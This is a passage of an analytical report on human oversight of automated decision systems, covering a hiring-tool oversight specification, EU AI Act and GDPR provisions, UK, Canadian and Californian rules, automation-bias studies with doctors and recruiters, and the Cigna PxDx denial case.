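| Fallback | The tool sends no automatic rejections | No invitation goes out, and the manager gets an alert | The rejection stays on hold, and the manager gets an alert | Automatic rejections stop until the auditor reports |
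| Record | The cut-off, the reasons, who chose it and when | The recruiter's view before and after seeing the score, and the time spent | The tool's proposal, the recruiter's decision and the time spent | The sample, the errors found and the applications reopened |

The biggest change to the tool is in the fallback row. In the original version, 1,800 people got a rejection if nobody acted. The new version has no default cut-off, so a manager can't adopt one without noticing, as Rekognition users could with its 80% default. But if the auditor is ill, some applicants wait longer for a correct rejection. An employer might reasonably prefer to send rejections on time and reopen mistaken ones, but then it needs a reverse function that works.

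The sampling column also needs a rule for when to stop the tool. For example, the auditor could stop automatic rejections if five or more of the 150 sampled applicants deserved an interview. If 1% of automatic rejections are wrong, the auditor would stop them in about 1% of months. If 5% are wrong, the auditor would stop them in about 88% of months. The employer can choose a stricter rule, but it should do so before seeing the results, so that nobody has a reason to explain the mistakes away.

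The workload row shows what happens when the employer grows. One recruiter does two of the four tasks, and those two take 35 hours a month. If applications rise from 2,000 to 3,000 and the proportions stay the same, the two tasks take 52.5 hours. A recruiter who has 40 hours for them can't keep up and, without this specification, would probably read faster. Under the specification, the remaining applications wait and the manager is told.

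The software company can't complete the table alone, because the employer is the one who knows its staff, its vacancies and how past hires performed. The company knows the tool's faults, builds the screens and the holds, and can measure in trials how long a careful review takes. It should supply the table with its own entries filled in and state what the employer has to add before switching on automatic rejections. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, likewise says that providers and deployers should have separate review processes.

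### General-purpose models have too many uses

A company that develops a general-purpose language model can object that it can't document intervention points for its product. People may use the same model to score job applications and to summarise medical records. The developer can't list the risk scenarios for every use, and a list general enough to cover them all would contain little more than "check important outputs".

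A specification should cover a particular use of a model, not the model itself. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* advises organisations to define oversight for each system individually, even when two systems are technically similar, and to include AI that comes from a third party or is embedded in another product. If a company builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model, that company should write the specification, because it chose the purpose, designed the screens and decided that a low score leads to a rejection. The AI Act's definition of a provider, quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, supports this because it covers a company that markets a system under its own name or trademark.

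The hiring company still depends on the model's developer for some entries in the table. It needs to know where the model tends to fail and when a new version arrives, because an update could invalidate the trials behind the table. The documentation developers prepare for regulators mostly covers other matters. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires them to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk within their own company: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses these duties. They concern who in the developer's company is responsible for large-scale dangers, so a recruiter would find nothing in them about a score of 84. The hiring company has to get the information it needs through its contract with the developer or by running its own tests.

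Sometimes there is no product company between the model's developer and its user. An employer who pastes applications into a general chatbot and asks for scores has created that use, so only the employer could write the specification for it. The employer also probably knows the least about the model, which is a good reason not to reject applicants based on those scores.

The objection is harder to answer for agents that receive a different task every day. A developer can specify kinds of action instead of uses, such as requiring the agent to get approval before it spends money, deletes records or writes to people outside the company. This covers the point of action, the fallback and the record fairly well, but not competence, because nobody knows in advance whether the person approving a deletion will need to understand payroll or patient files. The specification can at least require the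 agent to name the subject of the decision, and let the organisation decide who may approve decisions on that subject.

### Paperwork can replace practice

AESIA's guide suggests 32 documents for human oversight: 20 from the developer, 11 from the deploying organisation and one from both. Only the last five deal directly with deliberate errors, the level of autonomy, the procedure for it and the means of stopping the system. Most of the others cover how the system meets other parts of the AI Act. An organisation can end up producing these documents and neglecting the oversight itself, and a small employer could spend its whole oversight budget on writing them.

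A document can also make a false assumption look official. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) lists assumptions that organisations wrongly make about human oversight, including that operators can do the task and will have appropriate intentions. "The recruiter reviews each application" is such an assumption until somebody checks it. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight which exists only in form can create an illusion of control and leave individual overseers to take the blame. A detailed specification could make this worse, since the company can cite the signed document as evidence of oversight.

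The best reply is to write entries that can be checked against the system's own records. An entry such as "six minutes per application" can be shown to be wrong, while "adequate time for review" is too vague to test. If the log shows that the recruiter went through 200 applications in three hours, they spent an average of 54 seconds on each, and the employer knows that its specification no longer matches practice. The ICO toolkit also recommends logging reviewers' decisions, including when they challenge or override the system. In the hiring table, the entries for time, workload, fallback and record can all be checked this way, but checking the entry for competence requires testing the person.

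The ten answers for one intervention point fit on a page, which is short enough for a recruiter to read before starting and for an inspector to compare with a day's log. If a developer can't fill that page because nobody has measured how long a review takes or decided what happens to unread applications, the developer has found a fault in the product before an applicant did. Gaube and colleagues found such a fault in their interview tool when they wrote down the roles and saw that the division of responsibility was unclear.

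None of this forces an employer to act on what it finds. If the log shows 54 seconds per application, the manager can hire a second recruiter, reduce the number of applications, or lower the review time in the specification from six minutes to one. The developer can make that last option harder by stating the shortest review time at which reviewers in its trials still caught errors, and by having the tool hold applications that a recruiter approves faster than that.

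## What the law asks of developers and operators

Laws can require an employer to act on what it finds in its logs. We can compare these laws by asking whether anyone must name the intervention points, who must name them, whether the people who act there need particular skills, and who checks compliance. The EU's AI Act comes closest to answering all four questions, although its main duties on human oversight do not apply yet.

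### When the AI Act's duties start

The Act attaches its strictest duties to high-risk AI systems, which include software that sorts CVs, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* explains that a tool that ranks job applications stays high-risk even if a manager signs off on the final hire. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission reasons that a person's involvement doesn't change what the system is for or the area in which people use it.

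These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The amending law cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

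Some systems may escape the high-risk duties for much longer, because a system already on the market before its start date takes them on only once its design changes significantly. If the software company first sells its hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model, and neither the company nor its private customers take on the new duties until the company redesigns it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. AI products change often, so many will probably lose this exemption quickly. Still, the rule gives developers a reason to launch early and leave a poor review screen unchanged.

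### What the developer must write and build

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the developer to supply instructions for use. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an unofficial text of the Act with the changes marked, these must include the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks, and the human oversight measures. They must also include any information the deploying organisation needs to interpret the output and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people.

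Article 13 requires the developer to name intervention points, in the form of "measures". Of the ten answers a usable specification needs, it is strong on the risk scenario and the information a reviewer requires. It has no separate item for how long the person has to act, how many cases one person can handle, what happens if nobody acts, or what the person must know. It also omits IEEE's central request, that developers state the competence operators need. The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", so an authority could argue that instructions without a workload figure are incomplete, but a developer could argue the opposite.

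Article 14 governs the design of the system. People must be able to oversee it effectively while it is in use, so as to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The developer must deliver it in a form that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong;
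- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when it is wrong;
- interpret its output correctly (what does a score of 84 mean?);
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely.

The overseer must be able to do these things, but a developer can comply fully even if the employer's recruiters never override a score. The item on automation bias is also weaker than it looks, because people can be aware of the bias and still defer to the system. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had learned to evaluate a chatbot's answers critically, and its errors still misled them.

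### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 specifies where people must intervene in remote biometric identification, such as a police face search. The deploying organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The system's log must identify those people.

How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether the two people work "separately". Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's signature and follows it, the figure stays near 30%. Separate review prevents this copying, but both reviewers may still misjudge the same blurred photograph for the same reason.

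The rule has a large exception. EU or national lawmakers can lift it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two-person review disproportionate. These are settings where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

Police who search recorded images are still covered by Article 26, which bars any decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. They must also obtain authorisation, within 48 hours at the latest, from a judge or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. But they don't need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. Several of the American wrongful arrests began with such an identification, so the ban on relying solely on a match would probably have mattered more in those cases than the authorisation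 requirement.

### What the deploying organisation must do

Article 26 of the Act requires the deploying organisation to assign human oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An employer breaks this rule if it assigns oversight to an untrained recruiter, or to a trained one whose corrections the software discards. "Support" presumably includes enough time, though the article sets no minimum.

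The employer must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the developer and the authorities. It must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace, and tell applicants that it is using such a system to help make decisions about them.

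The duty to follow instructions gives a developer's wording legal weight. If the instructions require a person to check every flagged rejection before it goes out, an employer that skips the check is probably in breach. If they recommend only "appropriate supervision", a breach is much harder to show. A developer can require a check, but it is less clear whether it can dictate how many recruiters the employer hires to do it, because Article 26 preserves the employer's freedom to organise its own resources.

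Some organisations must also describe in writing how they will carry out the oversight measures. Article 27 requires this as part of an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights, which they send to the authority. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use certain credit and insurance systems, but not to an ordinary private employer with a hiring tool.

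Article 4 covers competence more generally and is much weaker. It originally required developers and deploying organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026 they need only take measures to support its development, and the new text adds that they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy" in any individual. The Official Journal of the European Union gives as reasons that strict duties don't suit every kind of organisation and that they burden small companies in particular.

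| | Article 4 | Article 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | All AI systems | High-risk systems |
| People | Staff and others who use AI for the organisation | Those assigned to human oversight |
| Duty | Take measures to support AI literacy | Assign people who have the necessary competence |
| Applies from | February 2025, weakened in July 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 |

A course may satisfy Article 4 even if nobody learns anything from it, but it would not satisfy Article 26, which requires the person to actually have the competence. The amendment did not change the wording of that requirement. But until December 2027, Article 4 is the only general rule on operators' skills that the AI Act applies to an employer with a hiring tool. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* sensibly advises businesses to keep records of the measures they take, but these records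 are evidence of effort rather than skill.

A large company that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 4 is not on the list of provisions that carry this maximum, and member states decide how to penalise breaches of it.

### Tools built on somebody else's model

When a company builds a hiring tool on another company's language model, Article 25 now requires the two to have a written agreement. It must specify what information, technical access and other help the model's supplier will provide so that the tool's developer can meet its duties. This gives the developer a legal basis for asking about known weaknesses, though the companies still have to negotiate the details.

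An employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for scoring applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the developer's duties. The original developer must then cooperate, which under the amended article expressly includes telling the new provider about known limitations and failure modes. The original developer can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. Many developers will have good reason to do so, which would leave the employer with a developer's duties but without the original developer's help.

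### What a harmonised standard changes

A harmonised standard is a voluntary technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is presumed under Article 40 to meet the requirements the standard covers. An authority that objects would have to show why the system falls short. A developer that doesn't follow the standard can still comply, but must itself show that its oversight measures meet the requirements.

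The presumption of conformity covers the requirements for the system itself, including Articles 13 and 14, but not deployers' duties under Article 26. Once the Official Journal cites the draft standard on human oversight, a software company that follows it will gain legal protection for its screens, holds and stop buttons. That protection will not cover an employer's choice of recruiter to oversee the system.

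The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared. If standards don't arrive or prove inadequate, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications", which create the same presumption of conformity. A developer that doesn't follow these specifications must justify its alternative as at least equivalent.

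For most uses in Annex III, including hiring, the developer checks its own compliance before selling the system, whether or not a standard exists. But developers of biometric systems can choose self-assessment only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, an outside assessment body must examine the documentation and the quality management system.

National authorities can investigate a system after it is on the market. If the same company makes the hiring tool and the general-purpose model behind it, the Commission's AI Office supervises that company instead, while national authorities remain responsible for the employers that buy the tool. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as those that deal with discrimination, can obtain documentation through the national authority. None of these bodies has to test recruiters before they start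 work.

Guidance could fill some of the gaps. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, more than three months after the deadline. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) points out that the draft covers only which systems are high-risk. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported that guidelines on the duties would follow. The amending law now requires those guidelines to cover Article 26 as well as Articles 13 and 14, so the Commission will have to explain what "necessary competence" means in practice.

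### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Applicants in the EU already have some protection ahead of 2027. Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

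In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities took the view that a token human gesture doesn't stop a decision from being "solely" automated. An employer who has somebody click on every rejection may therefore still be making solely automated decisions. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The recruiter who presses the release button without looking fails this test, while one who reads each application on the shortlist and can depart from the ranking probably passes. Nobody reviews the 1,800 automatic rejections.

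The EU's Court of Justice went further on 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender alone had made the decision. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise SCHUFA could avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to the lender, which might be unable to explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

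The ruling therefore shifts attention from whether a person acts last to how much that person's assessment affects the outcome. If recruiters invite nearly everyone the hiring tool scores highly and nobody else, the scoring may count as the decision even though a recruiter signs each invitation. The court did not say what share of cases would be enough. Baum and Laux also treat a score's legal status as a separate question that their causal definitions can't settle. That seems right, because a recruiter can be causally necessary for every invitation and still add nothing to the score.

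Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed clarifying that companies can rely on its exceptions even where a person could have taken the decision. Member states seemed unconvinced. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the campaign group EDRi, found that the changes to Article 22 appeared to have been dropped from a draft dated 20 February 2026, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its final position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It will next negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing article applies until they produce a new law.

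### Can Article 14 protect people more than Article 22?

Baum and Laux argue that a person who approves everything unread has still taken part in the decision, which is all that the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require. Effective oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a person who is prepared and able to intervene, so a good overseer outside the decision process may protect people better than a careless approver inside it.

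The comparison is fair to the wording of Article 22 but less fair to the law in practice, because after the 2018 guidelines and the SCHUFA judgment an employer can't safely rely on a careless approver. Baum and Laux also compare a well-implemented Article 14 with a badly implemented Article 22. Article 14 can also fail in practice, because it requires a system that people *can* oversee, and an employer may then assign the oversight to somebody who has no time for it.

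Their conclusion still holds for errors that no single case reveals. Suppose 90 of the hiring tool's 1,800 monthly rejections, or 5%, are wrong. If 2% of rejected applicants ask for a human review, the employer looks at 36 cases. Unless wrongly rejected applicants are more likely to ask, it finds about two errors and has no particular reason to suspect a pattern. An auditor who reads a random sample of 150 rejections finds seven or eight errors, and can stop the tool before the same fault affects next month's applicants.

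Article 22 is more useful than Article 14 to an individual rejected applicant because it can give that person a right to have somebody reconsider the case. Article 14 gives no such right, and the auditor's sample leaves more than 80 of the 90 wrong rejections in place. The AI Act entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, but that entitlement doesn't include a review of the decision.

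Since the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, an employer will eventually have to satisfy both. The GDPR calls for a person who can reconsider individual cases, while the AI Act calls for a person who monitors the system and can change or stop it. An employer needs both roles to examine individual decisions and the patterns across them.

### The United Kingdom, Canada and California

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. These rules took effect in February 2026, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

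The UK has made automated decisions easier to use. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The ICO won't accept token human intervention, but the statute doesn't require anybody to list intervention points or state what a reviewer must know. Most employers in the ICO's recruitment study wrongly believed that their tools only supported decisions. An employer that makes this mistake may never offer the safeguards.

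Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is the most systematic of these rules, though it is a government policy that binds federal departments, not a statute for private companies. A department's answers to a questionnaire determine which of four impact levels its system falls under. Level I covers brief, reversible effects, and level IV covers irreversible ones. Systems at levels I and II may decide without a person's direct involvement, but at levels III and IV the department must define where people take part, and a person must make the final decision.

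Training requirements also increase with the impact level. From level II, staff must have documentation on how the system works. At level III they must also complete training courses, and at level IV the training must recur and the department must have a way to verify that staff completed it. The government updated the directive in June 2025 and gave departments with older systems until June 2026 to adapt. Linking both training and human review to impact makes sense because departments then put the most effort into review where mistakes are hardest to undo. However, the directive requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact systems even if a monthly audit would catch more errors.

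California takes another approach, in privacy regulations that its authorities approved in September 2025. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in significant matters such as hiring. A business avoids these rules if a person is sufficiently involved, which means that the person must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse it together with other relevant information;
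- have authority to make or change the decision.

Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The first condition makes competence part of the definition of human involvement, so a recruiter who can't interpret a score of 84 doesn't count, however long they look at it. But businesses also have a reason to overrate their reviewers. If a business decides that its reviewers qualify, it doesn't have to give applicants the notices and other rights that the rules would otherwise require, and it makes that decision itself before any regulator asks.

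### Skills that organisations assign but need not prove

| Law | Who must name intervention points? | What skill does the person need? | Must anyone prove the skill? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | Developer | "Necessary competence" | No set test | Usually the developer first, then authorities |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Nobody | No fixed level | No | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems |
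| GDPR, Article 22 | Nobody | Competence to change the decision, under the guidelines | No set test | Data protection authorities and courts |
| UK Act of 2025 | Nobody | Enough for "meaningful" involvement | No set test | ICO and courts |
| Canada's directive | Department, at levels III and IV | Training that rises with impact | Only that staff completed it, at level IV | Department, with peer review from level II |
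| California's regulations | Nobody | Ability to interpret and use the output | No set test | State privacy agency and attorney general |

None of these laws requires a reviewer to pass a test before starting work. Canada's highest level comes closest, but it only requires verification that reviewers attended training. Every physician in the Pakistani trial had completed the course and would have met that requirement. Article 26 requires actual competence, so an authority could challenge an employer whose recruiter plainly lacks it. But while the Act's logging rules require the names of people who verify biometric matches, they don't expressly require a record of what reviewers decided, so an inspector may have little evidence beyond a job description and a certificate.

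Lawmakers have a reasonable excuse not to prescribe an examination, since recruiters, radiologists and border guards need different skills. They could still require each organisation to choose a suitable test and keep the results. For the hiring tool, the employer could set a minimum number of errors that the recruiter must catch in a test batch. The Commission could recommend such tests and records in its guidelines on Article 26 without a change to the Act.

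## Why a named reviewer may change little

An employer can assign a competent recruiter to oversee its hiring tool, give that recruiter the power to overrule it, and still let through nearly all of the tool's mistakes. Such oversight is nominal, meaning it exists in a document or a job title but doesn't change outcomes. It can develop without anyone being lazy or dishonest, because checking a machine that is usually right is hard to do well. Psychologists who studied industrial plants and flight decks knew this decades before language models were in use.

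### Bainbridge's paradox

Engineers who automate a plant usually leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that people can do these jobs only if they still run the plant by hand, which automation stops them from doing.

People who run a plant all day practise the necessary movements, use what they know about how it behaves, and keep track of what it is doing now. Those who only watch become clumsy at the controls, recall less of what they knew, and lose track of the plant's current state. Getting back up to date takes time. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. In an emergency, operators don't have that time, and they need more skill than on an ordinary day because something unusual has gone wrong.

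Bainbridge, citing experiments from 1950, says that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore use alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A reviewer can likewise click "approve" without noticing what they are approving.

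The paradox also applies to judging the machine's decisions. Bainbridge calls this task impossible when a company installed the computer because it decides better than people, since the person checking it has no obvious standard for saying that it is wrong.

Not all of this applies to a recruiter, who reads a new text every few minutes rather than watching a dial or landing an aircraft. The half-hour limit may not apply, and the colonoscopy studies leave it unclear how quickly professionals lose skill. Recruiters are more likely to share the problem of having no standard for judging, though this depends on the task. Checking a nurse's registration number against the official register is easier than predicting who will be a good nurse, so a person can usefully check the number even if the tool predicts better.

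### How a careful recruiter stops checking

Suppose the employer requires a recruiter to confirm all 1,800 of the hiring tool's monthly rejections, 90 of which are wrong. In the first week the recruiter reads every application carefully, at six minutes each. Only one rejection in twenty is wrong, so even a recruiter who never misses a mistake finds just one every two hours. The rest of the reading confirms the tool's decisions, and the recruiter's attention drifts.

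The recruiter also sees the tool's verdict before the application. A two-year career gap that might have meant nothing on its own now looks like the reason for the rejection. If the screen shows only the tool's summary, the recruiter can't discover that the tool misread a certificate, because the summary contains the same error.

Reviewing 1,800 applications at six minutes each takes 180 hours, more than one person works in a month. The employer allows 30 hours, or one minute per application. Confirming a rejection takes one click, but reversing it requires a written reason and a call to the manager, which together take about 15 minutes. Reversing all 90 mistakes would take 22.5 of the 30 hours, so even a recruiter who spotted every mistake couldn't correct them all and meet the target.

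After a year, the recruiter has confirmed about 20,000 rejections and assessed hardly any applications without the tool, so mistakes have become harder to notice. The manager sees that the recruiter agrees with the tool 99% of the time, takes this as proof that the tool is accurate, and cuts the hours again. The log still shows that a qualified person approved every rejection.

The right remedy depends on what went wrong. Extra time helps little if a recruiter sees only the tool's summary. A recruiter who is given the full application also needs more than a minute to read it.

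### Recent experiments with doctors

Automation bias first became familiar from cockpits and from software that marks medical images. Recent experiments often use language models, whose answers come with reasons and sources that a reviewer can check. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they recorded their own answer, then saw one from CORA, an assistant that searches medical texts and cites what it finds. They judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

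The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, a large gain. But someone who wants them to oversee the assistant needs to know how accurate it would have been without them, which can be calculated from the study's counts.

| Who decides | Correct answers out of 736 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Physicians after seeing CORA's answer | 608 | 82.6% |
| CORA alone | 644 | 87.5% |
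| Somebody who always knew whether to trust the physician or CORA | 692 | 94.0% |

The physicians would have done better, on average, if they had always copied CORA's answer. They rightly kept their own answer in 31 cases where CORA was wrong, but ended up with a wrong answer in 67 cases where CORA was right. The last row shows that the physicians knew things CORA got wrong, but couldn't tell well enough when to rely on their own knowledge.

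Wrong advice was more persuasive when its citations seemed to support it. In 48 cases a physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to. These numbers are small, and the citations weren't assigned at random, so physicians who already doubted themselves may have been more likely to see support. Still, in those 23 cases the physicians usually gave up a correct answer even though they had done what we would want of a careful reviewer, forming their own view and then looking at the evidence.

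Exam questions probably understate what doctors contribute, because a real patient can supply information that isn't in the text. But *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on second opinions from language models, summarises several other trials that show a similar pattern. In a 2024 trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better than physicians with conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone did well. In a 2026 trial, AI helped doctors whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors working with it did not automatically beat the AI alone.

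Some studies report much lower rates of automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38, or about 7% of all assessments, introduced one. In a trial of AI for lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer that could have harmed the patient in 12 observations, or 0.2%.

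Both rates are calculated over all the cases, including those in which the AI was right. Calculated the same way, the dermatology study's result also looks reassuring, because physicians gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one in 17 of 736 cases, or 2.3%. But they could have made that mistake in only 48 cases, and they made it in 35% of those. A hospital can use the lower rate to estimate how many such errors to expect if the AI stays as accurate as it was in the study. The higher rate is better evidence of what the reviewers add, and of what would happen if the AI got worse.

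### Recruiters and bankers who often ignored the AI

Reviewers can also disagree with a system constantly and still pass on its bias. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers then used the results to train AI models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" version took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men, while the "fair" version left both out.

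Each professional then made twelve choices, each between two applicants. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic one. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also paid participants according to how well a chosen applicant had performed.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Most participants would have earned more money by following either version every time.

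The generic AI still changed who got chosen. Without AI, participants favoured women. With the fair version this preference disappeared, and with the generic version it turned into discrimination against women. Reviewers who follow an AI 55% of the time can look independent while passing on its bias. If an AI prefers the man in 1,000 pairs of equally good applicants and reviewers follow it 55% of the time, 550 men and 450 women get the job. Each reviewer can point to many times they overruled the AI, and the bias is visible only in the total.

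In interviews afterwards, 13 of the professionals said why overruling an AI is difficult at work. They saw themselves as representing their employer's view and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted to know what to look for when deciding whether to override, and whether their earlier decisions had turned out well. The experiment's stakes were a few euros and the job was adding up numbers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real hiring. But the participants made this kind of decision for a living and had received a warning that real recruiters may never get. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that fairness takes more than human checks on AI suggestions.

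### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per claim

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the insurer Cigna did this. Cigna kept a list, called PxDx, of the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses, and software turned down claims that didn't match the list. Former employees said the company's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening a patient's file, and one of them said that signing fifty took ten seconds.

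Internal records showed over 300,000 such denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims. The software was a simple matching list, not a model that had learned from data, but the doctors were in the same position as someone who approves an AI system's outputs.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would presumably have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated in a company document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 285,000 of 300,000 denials would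 go unchallenged.

The doctors had the skill to judge these claims, but they lacked time and information. We can estimate the time they would have needed from Cigna's own target for another kind of review. A later article, reposted by the campaign group PNHP, says that in early 2022 the company expected a doctor to decide a request for advance approval of a treatment in four minutes. At that speed, 300,000 claims would take 20,000 hours, which would occupy about 60 doctors full time for two months. Alan Muney, who led the team that built the system, said that reviewing each denial by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors.

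It is less clear whether the doctors had real authority to refuse. Cigna sent them monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases. Debby Day, a doctor who worked for the company for nearly 15 years, handled cases prepared by nurses, not by the PxDx software. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), she said she kept finding files with the wrong name, body part or disease. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, and Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial. By her account, her managers put her on a performance plan and told her to work faster. Her experience suggests that doctors can catch errors by opening the file, but that pressure to work faster might discourage them from doing so.

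Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews take place after treatment, so nobody is refused care.

Patients filed a proposed class action against Cigna in California in 2023. Under Cigna's policies, a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and the patients argued that the algorithm had decided instead. Cigna replied that it had discretion to interpret its plans as allowing this. In 2025 the judge called that interpretation an abuse of discretion and let part of the case continue, according to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed*. The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, with permission to amend them, because the patients hadn't identified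 plan terms that entitled them to payment.

InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reported that Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not handled the claims of three patients, including the one the case is named after, and that the patients had no evidence to the contrary. A doctor's signature on a denial letter evidently doesn't tell a patient how the doctor reached the decision.

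By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents in the case, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

### A "second opinion" on Austrian jobseekers

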